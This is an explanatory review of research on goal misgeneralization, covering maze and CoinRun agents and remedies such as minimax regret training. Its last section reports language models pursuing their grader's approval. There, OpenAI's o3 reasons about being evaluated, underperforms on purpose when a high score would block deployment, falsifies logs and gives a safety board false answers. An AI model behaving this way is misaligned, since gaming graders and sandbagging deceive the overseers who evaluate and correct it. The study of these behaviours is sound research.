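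The scores were 89.73% accurate on pairs left out of the fitting. This figure excludes near-ties, where the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points. It is also an average over a larger group of about 300 agents, including some that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

To find out what drove the agents' choices, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that shared a feature, such as all crosses or everything red. Shape usually had more influence than colour, but not always. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Of all the features, the cross shape had the most influence and black had the least. The maze walls were black, so that colour did little to distinguish the goal.

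### Goals that outlast their training

The first stage of training clearly affected what agents preferred after the second. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. Afterwards it valued crosses, but it still preferred blue objects and diamonds much more strongly than an agent trained only on the red cross. The same pattern held on average across the two-stage agents. No blue or diamond-shaped object appeared in the second stage, so training neither rewarded nor penalized the agent for reaching one.

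The result differed when the two goals shared a feature. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". If an animal has already learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Brown and Young note that their model of the agents closely resembles a standard model of this kind of learning.

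In the agents' training curves, performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. In some sequences it did not drop, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. An agent that already goes to red objects will reach a red cross even if it ignores shape, which suggests that training has little to correct in these cases.

The order of the goals mattered when they shared a feature. The cross shape often ended up with much less influence if it appeared in the second goal rather than the first. When the goals had nothing in common, the researchers saw no strong effect of order.

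These results don't support the idea that the final task and the simplicity of its solutions alone determine what an agent pursues. But the test isn't decisive, because each stage lasted only 3 million steps, compared with the 200 million that Langosco and colleagues used. Brown and Young acknowledge that values learned earlier might have less influence after much longer training.

### Predicting a goal from its training history

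Brown and Young also tried to predict each agent's choices from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

The first step is to give every object a score:

v = φ · Sw

Here φ has ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 otherwise. The ten changeable numbers are w. S is a fixed table that determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much learning about one feature affects the others.

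The scores then give the probability of each outcome in a maze with two objects, A and B:

P(reaches A first) = e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object.

Next, the method simulates training. In a stage with a single object, it adjusts w in 100 small steps to increase this quantity:

J = P + τh(P)

P is the probability of reaching the goal, and h(P) is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when P is one half. The first term pushes P towards 1 and the second pulls it back towards one half. They balance when the goal's score reaches 1/τ, so a smaller τ describes a more reliable agent. Any second stage starts from the w that the first stage produced.

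Finally, the researchers adjust S, τ and the starting value of w so that the predicted choices better match the real ones. These 57 numbers are the same for every agent, and only the training history differs.

A simplified example shows how the method produces both the preference for shape and the lasting influence of the first goal. Suppose every feature's score starts at 0, scores for shapes rise four times as fast as scores for colours, features don't affect each other, and training stops when the goal's total score is 4. The agent trains on a red cross and then on a red ring.

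| | Cross | Ring | Red | Score of the current goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on the red cross | 3.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 4 |
| After further training on the red ring | 3.2 | 2.56 | 1.44 | 4 |

*A simplified example with invented numbers.*

In the first stage, the score of 4 splits four to one, so the cross shape gets 3.2 and red gets 0.8. If we then offer the agent a blue cross and a red ring, the blue cross scores 3.2 and the red ring scores 0.8. When the agent reaches one of them, it has a 1 / (1 + e^(−2.4)), or about 92%, chance of being the blue cross.

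At the start of the second stage, the red ring already has a score of 0.8 because it is red. It needs only another 3.2 to reach 4, and this again splits four to one, so the ring shape gets 2.56 and red rises by 0.64 to 1.44. The cross keeps its 3.2, since no cross appears in this stage. Given a choice between a cross and a ring of the same colour, the agent still chooses the cross about 65% of the time. It prefers the red cross, with a score of 4.64, to the red ring it has just trained on.

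If the second goal had been a blue ring, it would have started with a score of 0. The ring shape would have gained the full 3.2, and the agent would have had no preference between crosses and rings. The ring shape gains less than this because the two goals share a colour.

The real features were less neatly separated. These are the strengths that Brown and Young obtained for the features of their training goals, where a higher number means that training raises the feature's value faster:

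| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

*Rounded from Brown and Young.*

The cross is only about twice as strong as red, and the diamond is weaker than both red and blue. With all the fitted values instead of the invented ones, the formulas predict that an agent trained on a red cross will reach a blue cross first in about 58% of episodes, a red ring first in about 9%, and neither in the remaining third.

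### How good are the predictions?

Brown and Young measured the error as KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly. The test used 298 agents, 190 of which had trained with a worthless object present.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Treat the three outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 |
| Use only the last training stage | 0.204 |
| Use both stages but ignore their order | 0.153 |
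| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Fit a score for every object to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

*From Brown and Young. Lower is better.*

The last row is a lower limit for any method that gives each object a single score, and calculating it requires watching the agent first. Latent policy gradients closes nearly four fifths of the gap between uninformed guessing and that limit, using only the training history.

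The error rose only slightly, to 0.153, when the researchers tested the method on agents whose training histories they had left out of the fitting. In a harder test, they fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training and tested it on agents with two. The error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing, so the method can generalize beyond the histories it was fitted to.

It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. Brown and Young also report 79.03% when they ignore episodes where the agent reached neither object. This can't change which object the agent reached more often, but it widens the percentage gap between the two, so fewer pairs count as near-ties. The extra errors therefore probably come from pairs in which the agent rarely reached either object.

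The 79.03% seems the fairer figure to compare with the 89.73% for Elo scores, which also predict only the choice between two objects. Both of the method's figures come from the data used to fit it, but its error rises only slightly for new histories, so reusing that data seems to make little difference.

Using only the last training stage made the predictions much worse, which confirms that earlier training matters. But ignoring the order of the stages made them only slightly worse. Brown and Young conclude that order explains a fairly small part of the differences between agents, and that their method may not fully capture the effect of order.

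These results all come from one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. The method also assumes that an object's score is the sum of the scores of its features. An agent that wanted red crosses but not other crosses or other red things would not fit that assumption.

### Colour or shape?

In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually influenced agents more than colour did, but colour had more influence when Langosco and colleagues gave their agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why, and traced much of the preference to the way computers store colour.

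A colour image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either of those two channels. Training doesn't determine which one it uses. The choice makes no difference while the line stays yellow, but it changes what the agent can detect in the tests. On a black background, a red line is invisible in the green channel and a green line is invisible in the red channel:

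| Channel the agent relies on | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Detects both | Detects only the gem |
| Green | Detects only the gem | Detects both |

*What the researchers' explanation implies for agents trained on a yellow line against a black background.*

An agent that relies on the green channel will go to the gem rather than the red line, and an observer will conclude that it prefers colour to shape. The same agent may choose a green line over the gem, which will make it seem to prefer shape.

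To test this explanation, the researchers trained 100 new agents with plain black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. This relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents, less than the researchers expected.

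One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. It seems to have learned something about the shape of a line as well as a preference for green.

Another result doesn't fit the explanation. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal, then gave them a choice between a yellow line and a red gem. In the red channel, the two objects are equally bright and differ only in shape, so the researchers expected the agents to choose the line. About half of them chose the gem, and the researchers say they can't explain this. Perhaps the green in the yellow line put some agents off, because the line they were trained on had none.

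Research on image classifiers also leaves open whether networks naturally favour shape. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) found that networks tended to group objects by shape rather than colour, as people do. Brown and Young cite this finding to support their own result. But the strength of the tendency varied greatly between networks that differed only in random seed, and fluctuated during training, although all the networks classified images about equally well.

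In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018) tested networks on photographic negatives, which keep an object's shape but change its colours. Networks with similar accuracy on normal images could differ widely on negatives, depending on factors such as their training data and starting weights. The researchers concluded that convolutional networks have no built-in preference for shape. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) points to later work arguing that these networks rely on local texture instead.

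The results from the two sets of mazes are compatible, because "colour" and "shape" are broad labels for whatever an agent can detect, which depends on the picture. In Brown and Young's mazes, each object has its own square of 16×16 pixels. In the largest mazes of the original yellow-line experiment, objects that remained visible were only one to four pixels in size, which leaves hardly any shape to learn.

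Size can't be the whole explanation, because most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line in small mazes where the shapes were visible. The two teams also used different networks and objects. Testing Brown and Young's objects with Ramanauskas and Şimşek's network would help separate these causes.

### The same training, a different goal

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Changing only the random seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on, was enough to change an agent's preference.

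A few of the 512 agents behaved unlike almost all the others. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Two others didn't prefer the white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. With so many agents and tests, some of the less extreme differences may be due to chance, and the researchers say this about one of them.

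Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so they can't separate the effect of the history from the effect of the random seed. Their averages over many agents are therefore more reliable than their results for individual agents, such as the one trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross. Seed differences may also explain some of the error in their predictions, since a method that uses only the training history can't predict them.

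Ramanauskas and Şimşek add that an explanation of a trained model's behaviour might not hold after retraining with a different random seed. They could check this in their small mazes because each training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor. They say such experiments would be infeasible for the largest AI models.

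## What kind of training makes agents pursue the reward in new situations?

Langosco and colleagues trained more CoinRun agents, with the coin in a random spot in some of the training levels. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of the levels made the agents far less likely to run past the coin in the test levels, and larger shares helped more. If these agents trained on the usual 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels.

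The other 98,000 levels varied only in layout. Agents learned from them to get past new obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Pursuing the coin and pursuing the right-hand end earned different returns only in the levels with a moved coin. Longer episodes in the monster gridworld had an effect similar to moving the coin, because they gave agents experience of boards without monsters.

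The proxy goal lasted longer in Maze I. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region at the top right of the maze, and tried region sizes from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but agents still used location unless the region was quite large.

In the coin experiment, a moved coin could be anywhere in the level, so "go right" failed completely in some training levels. In the cheese experiment, cheese placed in a small region was always near the corner, so "go to the corner, then look around for the cheese" worked in every training maze, however many there were. An agent trained this way never had to find cheese on the far side of the maze.

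### When a wrong goal is good enough

The theorem on rare distinguishing levels in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, uses four numbers, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- α is the share of distinguishing levels in training.
- β is their share afterwards, which is larger than α.
- C measures how much is at stake in a distinguishing level. Some policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly falls short of the best return there by more than C.
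- ε is the tolerance of training, which may produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

In all the other levels, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the rewarded goal. Write V(π; training) for the average return of policy π on the training levels and V(π; later) for its average return afterwards, both under the true reward. The theorem says that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in the later levels and satisfies both of these:

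V(π; training) ≥ best V(training) − ε

V(π; later) < best V(later) − βC

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level. This policy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. After training, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

For example, suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 2%, and 95% of later levels are distinguishing:

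| | Best policy | Policy that pursues the proxy goal |
|---|---|---|
| Return in an ordinary level | 1 | 1 |
| Return in a distinguishing level | 1 | 0 |
| Average in training | 1 | 0.99 |
| Average afterwards | 1 | 0.05 |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only.*

Training with a tolerance of 2% may stop at any policy with an average return of at least 0.98, including the one with the wrong goal. That policy then loses 95% of the return in the later levels.

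Abdel Sadek and colleagues stress that the theorem shows what is possible and doesn't model inductive bias, so it doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a policy. It also doesn't guarantee safety when α is larger than ε. With 10% distinguishing levels and the same 2% tolerance, a policy can earn nothing in a fifth of those levels and still average 0.98. It could, for example, have learned to fetch the cheese from most of the maze but not from one part of it.

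### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

A policy's regret in a level is the gap between the best possible return and the return the policy gets. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose judging a policy by its highest regret in any level. Minimax regret training searches for the policy that makes this highest regret as low as possible. We can think of it as a game between the agent and an adversary, a program that keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is highest. As the agent trains on those levels, its regret there falls, and the adversary chooses others.

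In the example, the policy with the wrong goal has a regret of 1 in every distinguishing level. The adversary can choose these levels every time, even though they make up only 1% of the original mix. The policy's regret is then 1, far above the tolerance of 0.02, so this kind of training rules the policy out.

The paper's second theorem makes this general. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then

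V(π; later) ≥ best V(later) − ε

for every possible mix of later levels. The reason is that the agent can see the whole level. A single policy could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on any mix, including a mix that consists of one level over and over. The paper also proves the converse, that a policy within ε of the best on every possible mix must be within ε of the minimax optimum.

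If a weaker adversary finds only levels whose regret is within η of the highest, the limit on the loss rises from ε to ε + η.

Hidden information can weaken the guarantee further. Suppose two levels look identical to the agent, but the reward is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent can do no better than choose a side at random, which leaves a regret of 0.5 that no training can remove. The adversary then gains nothing by choosing levels with a regret below 0.5, so the agent could keep a wrong goal that gives it a regret of up to 0.5 in other levels. The CoinRun agent doesn't see its whole level either, so only this weaker form of the theorem would apply to it.

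An adversary that minimized the agent's return would be much less useful, because it would choose impossible levels. If walls cut the cheese off from the mouse, every policy gets a return of 0 and the agent learns nothing. Regret is also 0 in such a level, so a regret-based adversary avoids it. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the return-minimizing version in a maze game, for most training mixes the cheese was out of reach in about 80% of the levels it stored. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

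Both theorems compare a policy with the best one possible. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that results of this kind can't separate a disappointing outcome from a harmful one. They suggest comparing the outcome with what would have happened without an agent. By that standard, a mouse that sits in the corner does no harm, since the cheese would have stayed uneaten without it. In another setting, where even the best agent improves matters only slightly, a policy within 2% of the best might leave things worse than no agent would. To count as catastrophic, an agent would also have to undo much of what is good in the existing world, such as the results of past human work.

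### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small maze games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%.

| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
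| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish usually apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

*From Abdel Sadek and colleagues.*

Ordinary training, called domain randomization, draws new levels from a fixed mix. When the mix contained a smaller share of distinguishing levels than the table shows, the agents did badly in those levels. They still played ordinary levels well, and in distinguishing levels they reached the corner, fetched the dish or carried surplus keys, so they had the skills but pursued the wrong goals.

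The researchers compared this with two regret-based methods. Prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It generates new levels, estimates the agent's regret in each and stores those with the highest estimates. It then trains the agent on levels from the store. ACCEL does the same but also edits stored levels, for example by moving a wall or the mouse's starting point, and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret. In the main experiments, these edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variants of a distinguishing level already in the store.

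Regret-based training usually needed fewer distinguishing levels than ordinary training to make agents pursue the reward. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based version succeeded with a share of 1%. ACCEL with exact regret values succeeded in all three games at every share above zero. At the smallest of these shares, the level generator would have produced only about 16 distinguishing levels in 200 million training steps, assuming it made one new level for each of the 256 copies of the game in every cycle. ACCEL can find and multiply even these few levels, which are too rare to have a noticeable effect on ordinary training.

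The same version of ACCEL failed when the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, because it had none to multiply. When the researchers allowed edits that could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL created distinguishing levels itself, and its agents learned the right goal.

Part of the advantage might come from extra computing time, since a regret-based run took about twice as long as an ordinary one. To test this possibility, the researchers extended ordinary training in Cheese on a Dish to 1.5 billion steps, more than seven times the usual length. At a share of 0.1%, the wrong goal gradually disappeared. At lower shares, the agents still did worse than most regret-based agents did after 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, because longer training should bring the policy closer to the best policy and so lower the tolerance, but it seems to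 do so slowly.

The share that ordinary training needs depends on the game. In CoinRun, 2% made a large difference, but ordinary training needed about 10% in two of these mazes. The share also depends on how the game is encoded in the agent's input. In Cheese on a Dish, the input contained six identical grids that marked the dish and only one that marked the cheese. The researchers had added the extra grids to make the dish easier to learn. With one grid for each, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares. The extra grids made little difference to the regret-based methods.

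The researchers also tested the trained agents in one maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. More advanced methods and larger shares of distinguishing levels generally produced agents that could fetch the cheese from more positions. But some agents still ignored it in a few positions, a failure that an average over many levels could easily hide.

Another experiment varied the size of the region where the cheese could appear, much as Langosco and colleagues did. Most levels had the cheese in the corner, and the rest had it somewhere in a region around it. Ordinary training gave poor results for every region size, even when the region covered the whole maze. Regret-based methods trained the agent more often on levels with the cheese away from the corner, and in some cases this was enough for it to fetch cheese from anywhere in the maze.

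### When the regret estimate is wrong

ACCEL's best results relied on exact regret values, which the researchers could calculate only because the mazes were so small. For Keys and Chests, their program compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests in every level. For most real tasks, nobody can calculate the best possible return. The researchers therefore also tested an estimate that works in any game:

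estimated regret = highest return so far in the level − current average return in the level

This formula fails to count mistakes that the agent always makes. Suppose an agent in a level with 10 keys and 3 chests spends most of its time collecting keys and always opens only one chest. Its estimated regret is 0, although it could have opened two more chests. In an ordinary level, it once opened three chests and now averages two, so its estimated regret is 1 and the adversary will choose the ordinary level.

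In the experiment, ACCEL with the estimated values did worse in Keys and Chests than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the agent rarely earning a high return by chance in levels with few chests. The bad estimates also hurt ACCEL more than they hurt prioritized level replay, apparently because editing levels gave ACCEL more room for error. The second theorem still holds, but it assumes an adversary that can identify levels with high regret.

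### Letting the agent ask for help

Trinh and colleagues didn't change how the agent was trained, but let it ask for help during the test. They trained one CoinRun agent with the coin at the right-hand end of the level and another, the expert, with the coin in random spots. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action. The agent asked when it was unsure, for example when the probability of its most likely action was unusually low compared with the training levels.

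In 1,000 test levels, the agent got the coin more often with help than without, even when it asked very rarely. But it usually asked at the far right wall, after passing the coin, and seldom when it came across the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. A program that detects unusual observations did about as well as random asking when the program used the agent's internal features.

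To find out how much the timing could improve, the researchers trained two more programs in the test levels to decide when to ask. The first, which received the game's picture, asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second, which received features from the agent's second-to-last layer, asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. This second program tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins lay.

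Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. Earlier layers could still contain information about the coin that later layers discard. In either case, we shouldn't expect an agent that ignores coins to become unsure when it passes one, so its uncertainty is a poor way to detect this mistake.

The expert stood in for a human supervisor. It had already trained on levels with moved coins, so in this experiment the researchers could have trained the first agent on those levels directly. They measured how success changed with the number of requests, but didn't estimate the cost of a supervisor's time.

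### Keeping two guesses about the reward

ACE, a proprietary algorithm that Armstrong and colleagues promote, generates more than one possible goal before settling on one. After training with the coin at the end of the level, their agent explored 50 levels where the coin was elsewhere. It mostly moved right, saving images but receiving no reward. ACE compared these images with the training images and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

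| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that moves right with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, using the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose between them | 71.70% |

*From Armstrong and colleagues.*

The person saw an example image for each candidate reward and picked the image that showed the intended goal. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. In a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, this agent went back for the coin.

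The paper claims that the agent uses no new reward information in the new levels. That is true of the version that averaged the candidates, but in the other version a person chose between two rewards, which is new information, even if only one bit. Both versions also learned from images of levels with the coin moved before the test, which the standard agent never saw. Even the better version missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and other researchers can't easily find out why because the algorithm isn't public.

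### Feedback from a language model

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to supervise an agent in Maze I. They trained the agent for 50 million steps with the cheese in a region at the top right, then gave GPT-4 a sample of its runs and asked how the training might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the agent couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location.

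The researchers then put the cheese anywhere in the maze and recorded 158 runs, without training the agent on them. GPT-4 chose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. For the last 25 million steps, the agent trained in the original mazes with the reward model's output in place of the game's reward.

The researchers report that changing the reward gave better results in the test mazes than the game's own reward for seven region sizes, most clearly for size 4, and no improvement for three. It couldn't have helped with a region of size 1, because the path to the cheese and the path to the corner were the same in every training maze. Any reward computed from the path would have given both goals the same score.

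With larger regions, the game's reward was already correct, but it neither rewarded nor penalized the agent for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Nait El Barj and Sautory attribute the improvement to the reward model, which penalized the agent for this. They describe training only one agent of each kind, so some of the differences between the agents may be due to the random seed.

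GPT-4 was useful even though it was bad at solving mazes. It solved only 5 of 50 mazes by itself, but when given 100 runs, half of which reached the cheese, it judged 77 of them correctly. Current language models would probably do better at both tasks.

### Finding the situations and getting the reward right

The remedies in these experiments all depended on levels in which the two goals differ. Trinh and colleagues' expert trained on such levels, ACE compared images from them, and GPT-4 judged runs in them. Minimax regret training doesn't require anyone to know the proxy goal beforehand, but it can search only the levels that its generator or editor can produce. If neither ever moves the cheese, the adversary can't produce a level that shows the agent ignores it.

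Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that developers can use simulators or learned models of the world to train agents in a very wide range of situations. This is reasonable for a robot that has to handle different floors and objects. It is harder to be confident about an agent that deals with people, because the simulator would have to include the unusual circumstances that reveal the wrong goal, and its designers are most likely to leave those out.

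Reading an agent's policy could help researchers decide what to vary in training. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a sequence of simple questions about what the agent observes. The agent learned to reach a goal and avoid lava in a small grid where both were always in the same places. The researchers could see from the tree that the agent hadn't learned the general task, and it got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. Getting stuck is closer to a capability failure than to a wrong goal, but they could still see from the tree which positions to vary. The weights of a deep network are much harder to read.

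Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels, though they acknowledge that it may not be. The assumption is safe in CoinRun, but in Maze II someone would first have to decide whether to reward reaching the red line or the yellow gem.

An incorrect reward could do more damage under minimax regret than under ordinary training. Suppose that in one level out of 10,000, a programming error lets the agent collect 100 points by jumping against a wall, while the coin is worth the usual 10. An agent that fetches the coin has a regret of 90 in that level. In ordinary training, ignoring the error lowers the average reward by only 0.009 points per level, so the agent may well never learn to exploit it. An adversary with access to the regret would choose this level again and again until the agent learned to jump against the wall.

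The adversary would also fail to expose a language model that pursues its grader's approval, if that approval earns reward in every situation the adversary can generate.

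## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning pursue their grader's reward?

The images the CoinRun agent received contained no sign that its play was being scored. A language model, by contrast, has already trained on an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, and some of that text explains how engineers train and test such models. The model can therefore know what a grader is, suspect that one is present and guess what it rewards. It could then pursue the grader's approval, even where that differs from what its developers meant to reward.

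Højmark and colleagues give a simple example involving a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training. A user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4. The researchers hand-picked this case, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

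### Thinking about the grader

Before o3 answers, it writes out a chain of thought. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya read these chains of thought for *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog. They studied a period of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training.

In tabletop games, players are "metagaming" when they use knowledge from outside the game to decide what their characters do. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario in its prompt. For example, a model is metagaming if it reasons about whether hidden tests will run on its code after submission, even if there are no such tests.

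Metagaming became more common during training, both in engineering tests and in alignment tests, which tempt a model to lie or cheat. A narrower kind of remark, that the model's alignment was being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the alignment tests but stayed at zero in the engineering tests. This training included no alignment environments.

In Log Falsification, a test in which the model has to record readings that break a limit, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. The stakes also mattered. In one quiz, the prompt said that this was an evaluation and that a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment, and the model talked about being evaluated much more often as training went on. There was no such increase when a score below the threshold would block deployment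 instead.

A model can think about its grader without obeying it. In a survey test, the model reasoned more about oversight and reward as training continued, but it gave a safety board false copies of its answers about as often at the end as at the start.

OpenAI then gave o3 further training, including safety training, before releasing it. This had very different effects on metagaming in different tests:

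| Test | End of capabilities training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

*Share of samples with metagaming, from Schoen and Nitishinskaya.*

In the quiz, deliberate underperformance also rose, from 1.7% to 10.8% of samples. In Log Falsification, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, but the cause is unclear. The model may have learned to report honestly for the intended reasons, or to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to distinguish these explanations.

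Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations sampled from OpenAI's internal traffic with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of model turns sampled from ChatGPT traffic. These figures only include reasoning that the models put into words.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model may act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it in its chain of thought, or it may write at length about graders and then do what it would have done anyway. Højmark and colleagues therefore ask whether the model would have acted differently if it had believed the grader rewarded something else.

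The researchers used fake documents to train a belief about the grader's preference into the model. They could have stated the preference in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. The method has four steps, shown here for a choice of programming style. A Python programmer can build a list in a single line, called a list comprehension, or step by step with a for-loop.

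1. The researchers describe an imaginary world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers comprehensions, and another in which OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops.
2. Another language model turns each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
3. One copy of the model trains on both sets of documents. A second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped.
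4. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI model acting on those preferences. If they did, a copy could simply imitate the behaviour they described.

The measure is the difference between the two copies. For a style f, such as using comprehensions:

gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't − rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader doesn't

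A positive gap means the model's behaviour shifts towards the grader's supposed preference, and a negative gap means it shifts towards the other party's.

The experiment includes a second party because an early version without one failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a European regulation preferred comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might use the grader's preferred style because it assumes that users like it too. This explanation no longer works if users want the opposite in the documents.

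For comparisons across styles and tests, the researchers convert each rate to log-odds before subtracting:

log-odds = log(rate / (1 − rate))

If a model already uses a style 97% of the time, that rate can rise by at most three percentage points, however strongly the model responds. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% or 100%. A rise from 50% to 52% is an increase of 0.08 in log-odds, while a rise from 97% to 99% is an increase of 1.12.

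To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. One version learned to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please every time. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points when the documents set the grader against users.

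On three other coding tests, though, the version meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that version, not the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the training moved it towards users on all four tests, but not far enough on these three. This explanation seems plausible to me. It also means that a change in the gap between two versions is better evidence than the size of the gap in one. The researchers accept that the size could be biased, for instance if the documents about the grader are more convincing than those about users.

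### More training, more attention to the grader

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from the same stretch of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. They used three pairs of programming styles and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. To test every combination, they fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, then gave each copy 14 kinds of coding task.

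On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party it conflicted with in the documents. The gaps between the other three parties changed much less, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to anything it read about an authority.

Results for individual tasks varied widely around the average. The gap between the grader and users clearly grew on short Python tasks and on a task that involves a promise, but it was uncertain whether it grew on ordinary programming exercises. It probably shrank on a set of ethical dilemmas, where the researchers put the probability of an increase at 17%. They also compared the grader with three opponents on each of ten more tasks, and the probability of an increase was above 95% in 20 of these 30 comparisons.

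The later checkpoints also mentioned the fake documents more often in their reasoning, so perhaps they had merely become better at remembering them. To test this, the researchers counted only the samples in which the model recalled a preference correctly and didn't mix up the parties. The gap still grew on average. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's samples on each of the ten additional tasks, and none on several, so the comparison depends on a small and unusual selection. All four checkpoints almost always answered correctly when the researchers asked them directly what the grader preferred, which is more reassuring evidence against this explanation.

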